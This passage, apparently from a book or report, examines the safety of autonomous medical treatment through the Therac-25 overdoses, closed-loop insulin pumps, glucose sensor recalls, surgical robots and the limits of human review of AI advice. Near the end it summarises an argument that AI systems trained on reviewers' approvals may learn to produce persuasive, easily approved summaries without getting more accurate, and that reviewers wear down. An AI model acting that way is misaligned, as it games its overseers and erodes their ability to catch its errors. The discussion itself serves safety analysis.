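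A benchmark can easily miss an error of this kind. If the misleading pattern occurs in one emergency in 500, a random test of 100 cases has an 82% chance of not including it. The model could then get every case right and go into service. After 500,000 flights, the fleet would have made the same error with about 1,000 patients, but its overall error rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. An operator would be more likely to notice if part of the fleet ran a different model, because death rates would then start to differ between the two groups of patients.

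## Delivering the treatment: doses, sensors and safety limits

Once the drone has decided to inject the man on the farm, that decision still has to become a quantity of drug in his blood. This takes up to five steps:

1. Command: the software sends an instruction, for example to push a syringe's plunger 20 millimetres.
2. Actuator: a motor moves the plunger.
3. Dose: the drug enters the body. If somebody has loaded a syringe of twice the usual strength, the same 20 millimetres delivers double the dose. If the needle has missed the vein, much less reaches the blood.
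4. Measurement: a sensor registers how much went in, or how the patient is responding.
5. Correction: the software compares the measurement with its target and changes the next dose.

The farm drone injects only once, so it can't correct a wrong dose with a later one. An insulin pump measures and adjusts the dose every few minutes, so it can make up for many small mistakes, but only if its measurements are right. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed patients in the 1980s, both the dose and the measurement were wrong.

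### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. An operator typed in the prescription each time, and the errors arose in delivering the treatment, not in choosing it.

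The doses below are in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Accident | Prescribed dose, where known | Later estimate of the dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | | 15,000 to 20,000, possibly twice | The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder. |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | | 13,000 to 17,000 | She died of her cancer in November, with a hip so damaged that she would have needed a new one. |
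| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | | Unknown, but probably much lower than in 1987 | She survived with scarring and a minor disability. |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | He died of complications of the overdose five months later. |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | He died of the overdose three weeks later. |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | He died in April of complications related to the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer. |

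The machine used one electron beam for two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it sent a weak beam through magnets that spread it out. For deep tumours it produced X-rays by aiming a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target and a cone-shaped filter that absorbed much of the energy. The strong beam was safe only with this X-ray equipment in front of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment.

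At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She then pressed the return key several times to accept the other values and switched on the beam. Meanwhile, one part of the program was still setting magnets for the X-ray treatment, which took about eight seconds. It checked for changes to the prescription only at the start of that period, so if she finished her correction before the eight seconds were up, it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings. Another part registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen displayed the prescription she wanted, but the machine combined X-ray settings with the turntable position for electrons. The software seems to have had no check that the two matched.

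Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault was hard to find because only a fast typist could trigger it. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce it. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and practised until he could type fast enough to cause the error at will.

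The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause. Before treatment, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which cannot exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a third position, meant only for lining up the patient with an ordinary light.

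### What the hardware had been preventing

The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same bug that caused the Tyler deaths. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger traced the blown fuses to the software error, but nobody was hurt because separate electrical circuits kept the beam from turning on.

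These circuits were interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions are met. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The same error that blew fuses on the earlier machine led to two deaths on the Therac-25, which makes the comparison about as close to an experiment as accident research gets.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, so it could not reveal the danger. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed it and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yakima's staff later cited that claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

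In September 1985, an independent consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's regulator asked for one that November. AECL added the sensor only after the last accident, along with a circuit that cut off the beam after one pulse above a fixed limit. The earlier system needed three high readings in a row to cut off the beam, which took 0.3 seconds, and the whole overdose in Tyler had taken less than one second.

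Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain every software fault was gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. His statement gives the best reason for an interlock, which is that the engineer who builds it doesn't have to know which bug will send the dangerous command.

### Why the operators continued

The first Tyler treatment stopped after a moment with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam fired again.

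The reading of 6 was false because the concentrated beam saturated the chambers that measured the radiation. They registered a very low dose when the real one was about 100 times too high. The operator, who was in effect the correction step, responded sensibly to the apparent underdose by giving more. Software that relied on the same measurement would probably have given the extra dose even faster.

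She had other reasons to carry on. Malfunctions were routine, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Malfunction 54 caused only a "pause", which the operator could clear with one key up to five times, whereas a "suspend" required a complete reset. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

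She also couldn't see or hear the patient, because he was in a shielded room, the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The first beam felt to him as if somebody had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. He then pounded on the door.

After that accident, AECL's staff told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses. The company had already investigated the Hamilton case and received a letter from Yakima, and by its own account it learned of the Marietta patient's lawsuit at about this time. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine fatally injured another man.

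Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that AECL's internal records were mostly unavailable. The software errors at Tyler and in the second Yakima case are well established, but those behind the other three accidents are not.

### Closed-loop insulin delivery

Insulin pumps are the best evidence that a machine can choose doses well without a person approving each one. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to acid build-up (ketoacidosis) over hours or days, while too much can cause seizure, coma or death within hours.

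A closed-loop insulin system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, software that predicts where it is heading, and a pump that adjusts the dose. Users of a hybrid system still have to enter their meals. A fully closed-loop system works without that information. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested one that uses the CamAPS HX app in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*.

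The randomised trial *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* is a fair test of automation because both treatments used a sensor and a pump, but only the closed-loop system used software to adjust the doses. Thirty-six adults with type 1 diabetes used each treatment for 12 days during their daily lives, without remote monitoring. The target glucose range was 70 to 180 mg/dL.

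| Share of time | Closed loop | Sensor and pump without automation |
|---|---|---|
| In the target range | 69% | 61% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The first row is a gain of nearly two hours a day. In the second, time with low glucose falls from about 50 minutes a day to 23. It matters that both improved, because a cruder system could prevent high glucose simply by giving more insulin, which would cause more lows.

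Some frailer patients also benefit. A review, *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis. A fully closed loop kept their glucose in range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual insulin, and slightly reduced the time they spent with low glucose. Outside trials, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had set up a free, open-source system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but the study had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the system.

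Insulin suits a closed loop unusually well. The machine reads one signal, gives one drug in small amounts and can soon measure the effect. An alert user can also drink juice if they feel shaky. The farm drone's injection has none of these advantages.

The trials are also too small to show how often a rare fault kills. Thirty-six people using a system for 12 days make 432 days of use. Even if a dangerous fault occurred once a year per user on average, there would be about a 30% chance of none occurring in a trial of that size.

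### One false reading and a dose cap

Suppose a simple pump aims for a glucose level of 100 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers this user's level by 50 mg/dL. The pump calculates each dose as

> dose = (sensor reading − target) / 50

If the sensor reads 250 when the true level is 100, the pump gives (250 − 100) / 50 = 3 units. That is enough to remove 150 mg/dL from somebody who has only 100. A level of −50 is impossible, so in reality the user would become dangerously low, and could lose consciousness, before the insulin had finished working. A limit of one unit per dose changes the result:

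| Sensor reading | True level | Cap | Dose | Calculated level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | None | 3 units | −50 (impossible, so a severe low) |
| 250 | 100 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 50 |
| 250 | 250 | None | 3 units | 100 |
| 250 | 250 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 200 |
| 100 | 250 | 1 unit | 0 units | 250 |

With the cap, the false reading lowers the patient's blood sugar to 50. That is still a serious low, but sugar can probably treat it if somebody notices. The fourth row shows the cap's drawback, which is that a patient with a correct reading of 250 comes down only to 200. The cap doesn't help in the last row, because it can only limit a dose, and here the pump gives too little.

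A cap on each dose can also fail easily. If the sensor stays stuck at 250 and the pump recalculates every five minutes, three capped doses will deliver the same 3 units within ten minutes. The limit therefore has to cover a period, such as one unit in three hours. A patient who really needs 3 units would then wait six hours for the last one. Real systems handle this better by subtracting the insulin still working from earlier doses, but designers still have to weigh protection from false readings against slower treatment when readings are correct.

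By the same arithmetic, a closed loop can correct for a weak pump but not for a sensor that reads too high. Suppose the sensor is accurate but the pump always delivers 20% less than the software orders. Starting from 250, the software orders 3 units and the pump delivers 2.4, which brings the user's level to 130. The software then orders 0.6 units and the pump delivers 0.48, which brings the level to about 106, without anybody having to find the fault. If the sensor instead always reads 150 too high, the loop keeps giving insulin until the sensor reads 100, which would require an impossible true level of −50. More frequent correction makes the overdose worse.

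### The FreeStyle Libre 3 alert

On 24 November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care warned users about a real sensor fault in the opposite direction, in which some FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The FDA then issued an early alert. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. FOX 13 News' *FDA* (2026) reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. By then, the FDA had put the recall in its most serious class.

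The FDA warned that people who trusted the readings might eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay their insulin. The main danger was therefore an error of omission, as in the last row of the table above. A pump that relied on the same readings would also cut the insulin, and a cap on the maximum dose would not prevent this.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the alert covered about 3 million sensors distributed in the United States and that all seven deaths occurred elsewhere. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* gives Abbott's figures, which put about 60 of the injuries in the United States. That would be about one reported injury for every 50,000 American sensors, but this rate is not a reliable measure of risk because many of the sensors may have worked perfectly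 and many injuries may have gone unreported. In the Therac-25 years, according to a government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The law has since required hospitals to report such incidents, but they can do so only if someone suspects the device.

Abbott attributed the false readings to a manufacturing issue, which explains why many sensors could fail in the same way. The totals do not show how many of the seven people died because of a false reading. They also do not separate patients who acted on a reading themselves from those whose pumps responded automatically, the distinction that matters most for autonomous treatment.

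Sensors can also err in different directions from one fault to the next. Abbott had recalled some Libre 3 sensors in September 2024 because they could read too high, as in the worked example. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths at that time. Safeguards designed after that recall to prevent only overdoses would not have covered the fault behind the 2025 recall.

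### Robots that clip and cut

Surgery is harder for the actuator. A pump only has to move a measured volume, while a surgical robot has to find soft tissue that shifts when touched and sometimes make an irreversible cut.

The best-known recent example is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H (Kim, Chen and Hansen, 2025). Its planner generates a short instruction in ordinary language based on the scene, and a second model turns this into movements of the robot's arms. If a grasp misses, the planner can issue a corrective instruction for another attempt. The system learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig organs, with captions describing each task.

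SRT-H successfully clipped and cut the bile duct and the artery on all eight pig gallbladders in its test. Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday that his team had focused on this step, one of about three large parts of removing a gallbladder. Some news reports mistakenly said that the robot performed the whole operation. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* counts 17 separate tasks in the clipping and cutting and says that the robot took longer than a human surgeon.

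The paper reports that the robot worked without human intervention. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* describes it as needing "only routine help from humans", which probably means practical tasks rather than surgical decisions. Eight successes are too few to show that the method is safe. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. An organ on a bench also does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

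Robots have since done some of this in living animals. *The surgeon's third hand* (Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2025) describes a system that held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, though as separate tasks and not a complete operation. Krieger's earlier robot, STAR, had already performed keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, according to New Atlas.

On 24 December 2025, the Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a live pig. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt, then corrected itself and finished the procedure. The 88% figure comes from the developer and covers one animal.

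With that 88% success rate, such a robot depends heavily on second attempts. If each of 17 tasks had an 88% chance of working first time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 without a retry in only about 11% of operations. Retrying works well for a missed grasp and reasonably well for a badly placed clip, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong duct.

No known test of this kind has involved people. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. DARPA's MASH robot would have to do much more than clip a duct that surgeons know how to locate, because it has to find the bleed first.

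### Comparing the safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards limits one kind of error and has little effect on others.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dose cap | A large overdose | Too little treatment, or the wrong drug at a normal dose |
| Restricted drug list | Use of the most dangerous drugs | A permitted drug for the wrong patient |
| Independent sensor | A fault in one instrument | A fault that both instruments share |
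| Reversible first step | Harm from a wrong diagnosis that the patient's response would reveal | Harm from the delay |
| Safe state on lost contact | Further treatment without supervision | Harm from stopping |

A dose cap works best for drugs like insulin, where a small dose often gives some of the benefit with little of the harm. But half a dose of a clot-dissolving drug may fail to clear a blocked artery and could still kill a patient whose aorta has torn. A cap on that drug would mainly protect against a pump fault or a wrongly loaded syringe.

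For such drugs, a restricted list is a stronger safeguard, since a drone can't inject a drug it doesn't carry. The Utah prescribing trials also use lists of permitted drugs. But if the drug is left off the list, patients with a blocked artery lose the treatment completely. Removing a drug therefore makes sense only when the software can't reliably tell who should receive it.

An independent sensor should measure the same quantity in a different way. The Therac-25 already had three switches on its turntable, but they all reported through the same software, and a separate position sensor gave the operators their own signal. Two glucose sensors from one faulty production batch would be much less useful than one sensor and an occasional finger-prick test. Even good independent sensors create a new decision, because they will sometimes disagree. If each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time,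 both will be wrong together in only one in 10,000 readings, but exactly one will be wrong in nearly 2% of readings. The machine can then detect an error but cannot identify which reading is wrong.

A reversible first step can settle some of these cases. If a person with diabetes is unconscious and the machine identifies low glucose as a possible cause, sugar is a good first treatment. The patient may wake within minutes if low glucose is the cause, and a modest rise in glucose usually does little harm if it isn't. There may be no equivalent for the man on the farm. A small trial dose of the clot-dissolving drug would not be a safe way to check for a torn aorta, and if his artery is blocked, more heart muscle dies with each minute spent on a gentler measure.

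Interlocks also stop good treatment when their sensors fail, and frequent false stops can get people into the habit of overriding them, as happened with the "P" key. AECL eventually made the process deliberately slower by requiring the operator to re-enter the whole prescription after every dose-related fault.

### When stopping is dangerous

The Therac-25 could be made safe simply by switching off the beam, because a patient whose treatment stops early can usually finish it another day. AECL later added a foot switch that the operator had to hold down to keep parts of the machine moving. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, and it makes a machine safer only if stopping is safer than continuing.

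If an insulin pump stops for several hours, a user with type 1 diabetes may develop ketoacidosis. A pump that adjusts its dose to sensor readings therefore needs a way to keep treating when it loses the sensor. A common solution is to return to a steady dose that a clinician set in advance.

This fallback needs as much testing as the automation, because people spend a good deal of time without the closed loop. In the 36-person trial, the closed loop ran 90.2% of the time, leaving more than two hours a day without it. In the dialysis trial, the one severe low during the closed-loop period happened while the software was off. A single case can't show that the lack of automation caused the low, but it does show that patients are not automatically safe once the automation stops.

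In surgery, the safe state changes from moment to moment. A robot can withdraw if it has not yet touched the patient, but if it is pressing on a torn artery it should keep pressing, even if its camera has failed, because letting go could kill the patient within minutes. Handing over to a distant surgeon helps only if the link works and has little delay. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports that engineers are still working on the delay between the surgeon's hand and the robot's, and that people had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery.

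Withdrawing a whole fleet raises the same difficulty. In February 1987, the FDA called for an end to routine treatment with the Therac-25 but allowed exceptions for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner see no simple way to decide when to forbid a device that also saves lives. Most Therac-25 patients could presumably go to another machine. But if a drone service treats people who have no other care, grounding it would cause some deaths while preventing others.

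For the drone on the farm, a rule such as "stop if the link fails" covers only the decision whether to inject. After an injection, leaving would be the worst choice, because the man may start to bleed or develop a dangerous heart rhythm. The drone should stay, keep monitoring his heart tracing, be ready to give a shock, and record the drug and the time of injection for the ambulance crew, who might otherwise give him a second dose.

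## When a human check is present but ineffective

Suppose instead that the farm drone has a working radio link, and a doctor in a control room has to agree before it injects the man. The drone now works at A2 instead of A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. This is less safe than it sounds, because the doctor has only a few minutes, a screen and whatever facts the drone has collected.

### What a check needs

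To prevent a wrong injection, the doctor needs five things at once:

- Time: enough minutes to look, think and answer before the drug goes in.
- Information: facts that could show the machine to be wrong. If the screen displays only the heart tracing and "heart attack, 95%", the doctor has no way to suspect a torn aorta.
- Competence: the knowledge that pain which peaks within seconds suggests a tear, and recent practice in judging such cases.
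- Authority: the freedom to refuse without trouble from an employer who counts every refusal as a delay.
- A way to stop the action: a command that reaches the syringe before the plunger moves, even over a slow link.

Even with a human in the loop, approval is a formality if that person lacks the information, the expertise or a way to stop the treatment in time. The Therac-25 operator at Tyler could have refused to press the "P" key, but she had a false dose reading and could not see the patient. A junior doctor might have every reading on the screen but not know that a weak pulse in one arm can be a sign of an aortic tear. A cardiologist might recognise the tear but press a stop button that takes effect ten seconds too late.

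### Approval, veto and review afterwards

If the doctor has three minutes between the drone's proposal and the injection, they might spend one minute answering the alert and opening the data, one reading the tracing and the man's answers, and one asking him another question.

Under prior review, the drone injects only if the doctor says yes. Under live supervision with a veto, it announces that it will inject in three minutes and does so unless the doctor stops it. Under retrospective review, it injects at once and a doctor reads the record later.

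| | The doctor is busy or the link drops | The doctor looks and suspects a torn aorta |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | The drone withholds the drug, which may kill a man with a blocked artery. | The drone withholds the drug. |
| Live veto | The drone injects, which may kill a man with a torn aorta. | The drone withholds the drug if the stop command arrives in time. |
| Retrospective review | Nothing changes for this man. | It is too late for this man, but the next one may benefit. |

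Approval and veto systems both give the doctor three minutes to review a proposed treatment. They differ only when the doctor doesn't respond, in which case the drone treats the patient under a veto system but not under an approval system. Doctors may often fail to respond in time if they each cover several drones. If each of ten drones proposes a treatment once every two hours, at random, there is about a 20% chance that another proposal will arrive during any three-minute review. A veto system also leaves a poor record, because silence looks the same whether the doctor agreed or was on another call.

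Retrospective review could miss the torn aorta. If the man dies after the injection, his death may be recorded as a heart attack, since both the tracing and the drone's diagnosis point to one. Unless somebody orders a post-mortem examination, the reviewer will see what looks like correct treatment of a disease that is often fatal. Retrospective review is easier to defend when a patient can stop the treatment, as with many of the repeat prescriptions in Utah's staged trials.

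### Doctors who accept wrong advice

A doctor can have all five things and still accept a machine's wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who distinguished automation bias from complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice. They explained both by how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling a busy doctor to be more careful won't achieve much, because the doctor's attention is already on other tasks.

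Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured the effect in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

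| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% range: 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% range: 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If its physicians did as well as the others on those, they put the correct diagnosis first only about 62% of the time on the three cases with wrong advice. They still resisted the bad advice more often than not, but a check that fails this often is a weak defence against an injection that nobody can undo.

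The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT. Its conditions were also unusual, because the advice was wrong in half the cases and nobody's life depended on the answers. Such frequent errors could have made the physicians more suspicious than normal or more confused. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover, which could matter a little in a trial this small.

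The follow-up study *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy by giving 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

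That is encouraging, though the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points and the design can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have made the remedy look more effective than it is. Because the researchers inserted them, there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same mistakes. ChatGPT's natural errors could be harder for those models to catch, since different models are trained on much of the same text.

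Showing doctors why the machine reached its conclusion may not protect them from its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy even when they also saw visual explanations.

Two studies of pathologists suggest how much the rate of harm can vary. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, its error led the pathologists into a new mistake. The same paper introduces the software, so an independent repeat of the trial would be useful.

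In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a less reassuring study, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent than about 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for a three-minute review.

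According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusions in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. In one of its examples, the model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, but a failing heart may be unable to handle that much fluid. A cardiologist would probably catch that error. The errors in the Pakistani trial were evidently harder to reject, even for physicians trained to doubt the AI.

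### The colonoscopy study

A reviewer also has to stay competent, which may be difficult if a machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The 19 endoscopists were experienced and still did some examinations without the software.

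The team compared only those unaided examinations, in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study does not prove that the doctors lost their skill, because it compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or avoid it. Anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software, and hurried doctors miss more. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found on their own beforehand.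 Lost skill could have outweighed the software's help, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also explain both the fall and the low rate with the software.

A change of habit, such as waiting for the software's marker instead of searching the whole screen, seems more plausible than doctors forgetting how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Regular unaided cases might therefore restore a control-room doctor's old habits within weeks, but not if the doctor never learned to judge chest pain without the machine.

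### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this worry to AI agents in general, meaning systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent may fail, so someone has to watch it while it works. But an agent produces more material than a person can follow, and people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely and start to rely on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent answer as correct. They also get less practice at the work itself.

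In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. An operator is there to take over on the rare occasions when the machine fails, but the more the machine can do, the less prepared the operator is to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add a newer danger, which comes from training AI systems on human feedback, as companies often do. A tired reviewer's quick approval looks the same as a careful one. If developers count both as success, the system may gradually learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. A drone retrained on doctors' approvals could become more persuasive to doctors but no better at recognising a torn aorta.

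This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers, essay writers and self-reports. The control-room doctor differs from a programmer who supervises an agent and also wants its task finished. Critics also say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task of judging such requests.

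They propose that the doctor record a diagnosis from the raw tracing and the man's answers before seeing the drone's. This should reduce anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, but the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first and still changed 38 correct ones. They also propose that the operator track whether review times shrink while approvals stay constant, enforce breaks, and keep the reviewer's pay independent of the number of treatments approved.

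The operator could plant known errors to see which doctors catch them. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 proposals per shift and the drones are wrong in 1 of 200. The doctor will see about one real error in ten shifts, which is too few to keep the doctor alert or to measure how well they catch errors. Adding one invented error per shift would raise the total to about eleven, and the operator would soon learn which doctors were approving everything. The operator would have to hold back the invented cases whenever a real patient was waiting.

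### What people in the field report

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, researchers and clinicians, between August and December 2025. Nearly all of them said the AI agents now in healthcare need continuous human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous", although companies market them as capable of independent clinical reasoning.

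The interviews also describe a check that seems to work. An assistant for programming deep brain stimulators (implants that send electrical pulses into the brain) cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Five minutes is not much longer than the three minutes the drone doctor has, but stimulator settings can usually be changed back.

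A professor of medicine said that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient care, where a follow-up visit allows correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. Another participant expected verifying the output to be a bigger bottleneck than generating it. If so, faster machines would put more pressure on reviewers.

The team found that responsibility was spread among the people involved. Developers call the system a tool, hospitals point to the seller's promises, and clinicians remain liable whether or not they follow its advice. A doctor who expects blame either way may approve or refuse treatment defensively, which makes the doctor's review a weak check on the system.

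Twenty interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. Many participants were researchers or students, and the participant list identifies only two as clinical end users, one of them a medical student. The participants' statement that no fully autonomous systems exist in clinical care refers to newer AI agents, so it is consistent with the existence of insulin pumps that already adjust doses without approval.

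### The case against waiting for a doctor

One drawback of human review is that reviewers discard good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, this did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. Physicians in NOHARM also left out appropriate steps that their model had suggested.

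All of these studies used written cases with the facts already gathered, so they leave out what a doctor might learn by talking to the patient. They still undermine the assumption that adding a doctor always improves the decision.

A human check also does harm by delaying treatment. As in the earlier example, the drug saves 3 lives per 100 heart attacks and causes 40 deaths per 100 torn aortas. The drone correctly estimates a 95% probability of a heart attack, and every three minutes of waiting causes 1 more death per 1,000 men. A careful doctor blocks 70% of the injections into men with torn aortas, but also 5% of those into men with heart attacks. An inattentive doctor blocks only 10% of the wrong injections and none of the right ones. All of these numbers are illustrative.

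| Time until the doctor decides | Net lives saved per 100 men, careful doctor | Net lives saved per 100 men, inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| 10 minutes | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 40 minutes | 0.77 | −0.28 |

Without any review, the drone saves 0.85 lives per 100 men. It is therefore worth waiting up to about 38 minutes for the careful doctor, but only six for the inattentive one. If the wait is longer than six minutes, the inattentive doctor's check is worse than none, because it delays treatment for every patient and protects almost none of them.

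This table supports letting the drone act alone when doctors are slow only if the 95% is right. If the drone is overconfident and the true figure is 85%, injecting without review loses about 3.5 lives per 100. Review by a careful doctor who answers within three minutes turns that loss into a gain of about 0.5, but review by an inattentive one still leaves a loss of about 3. If no careful doctor can answer in time, the best choice at that probability is to withhold the drug unless new facts make a heart attack more likely.

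As a compromise, the drone could wait for the doctor and inject if nobody has answered after, say, ten minutes. But this turns prior review into a veto with a longer time limit. It brings back the danger that the injection kills a man with a torn aorta because a doctor was too busy to stop it.

### ADVOCATE and the machine supervisor

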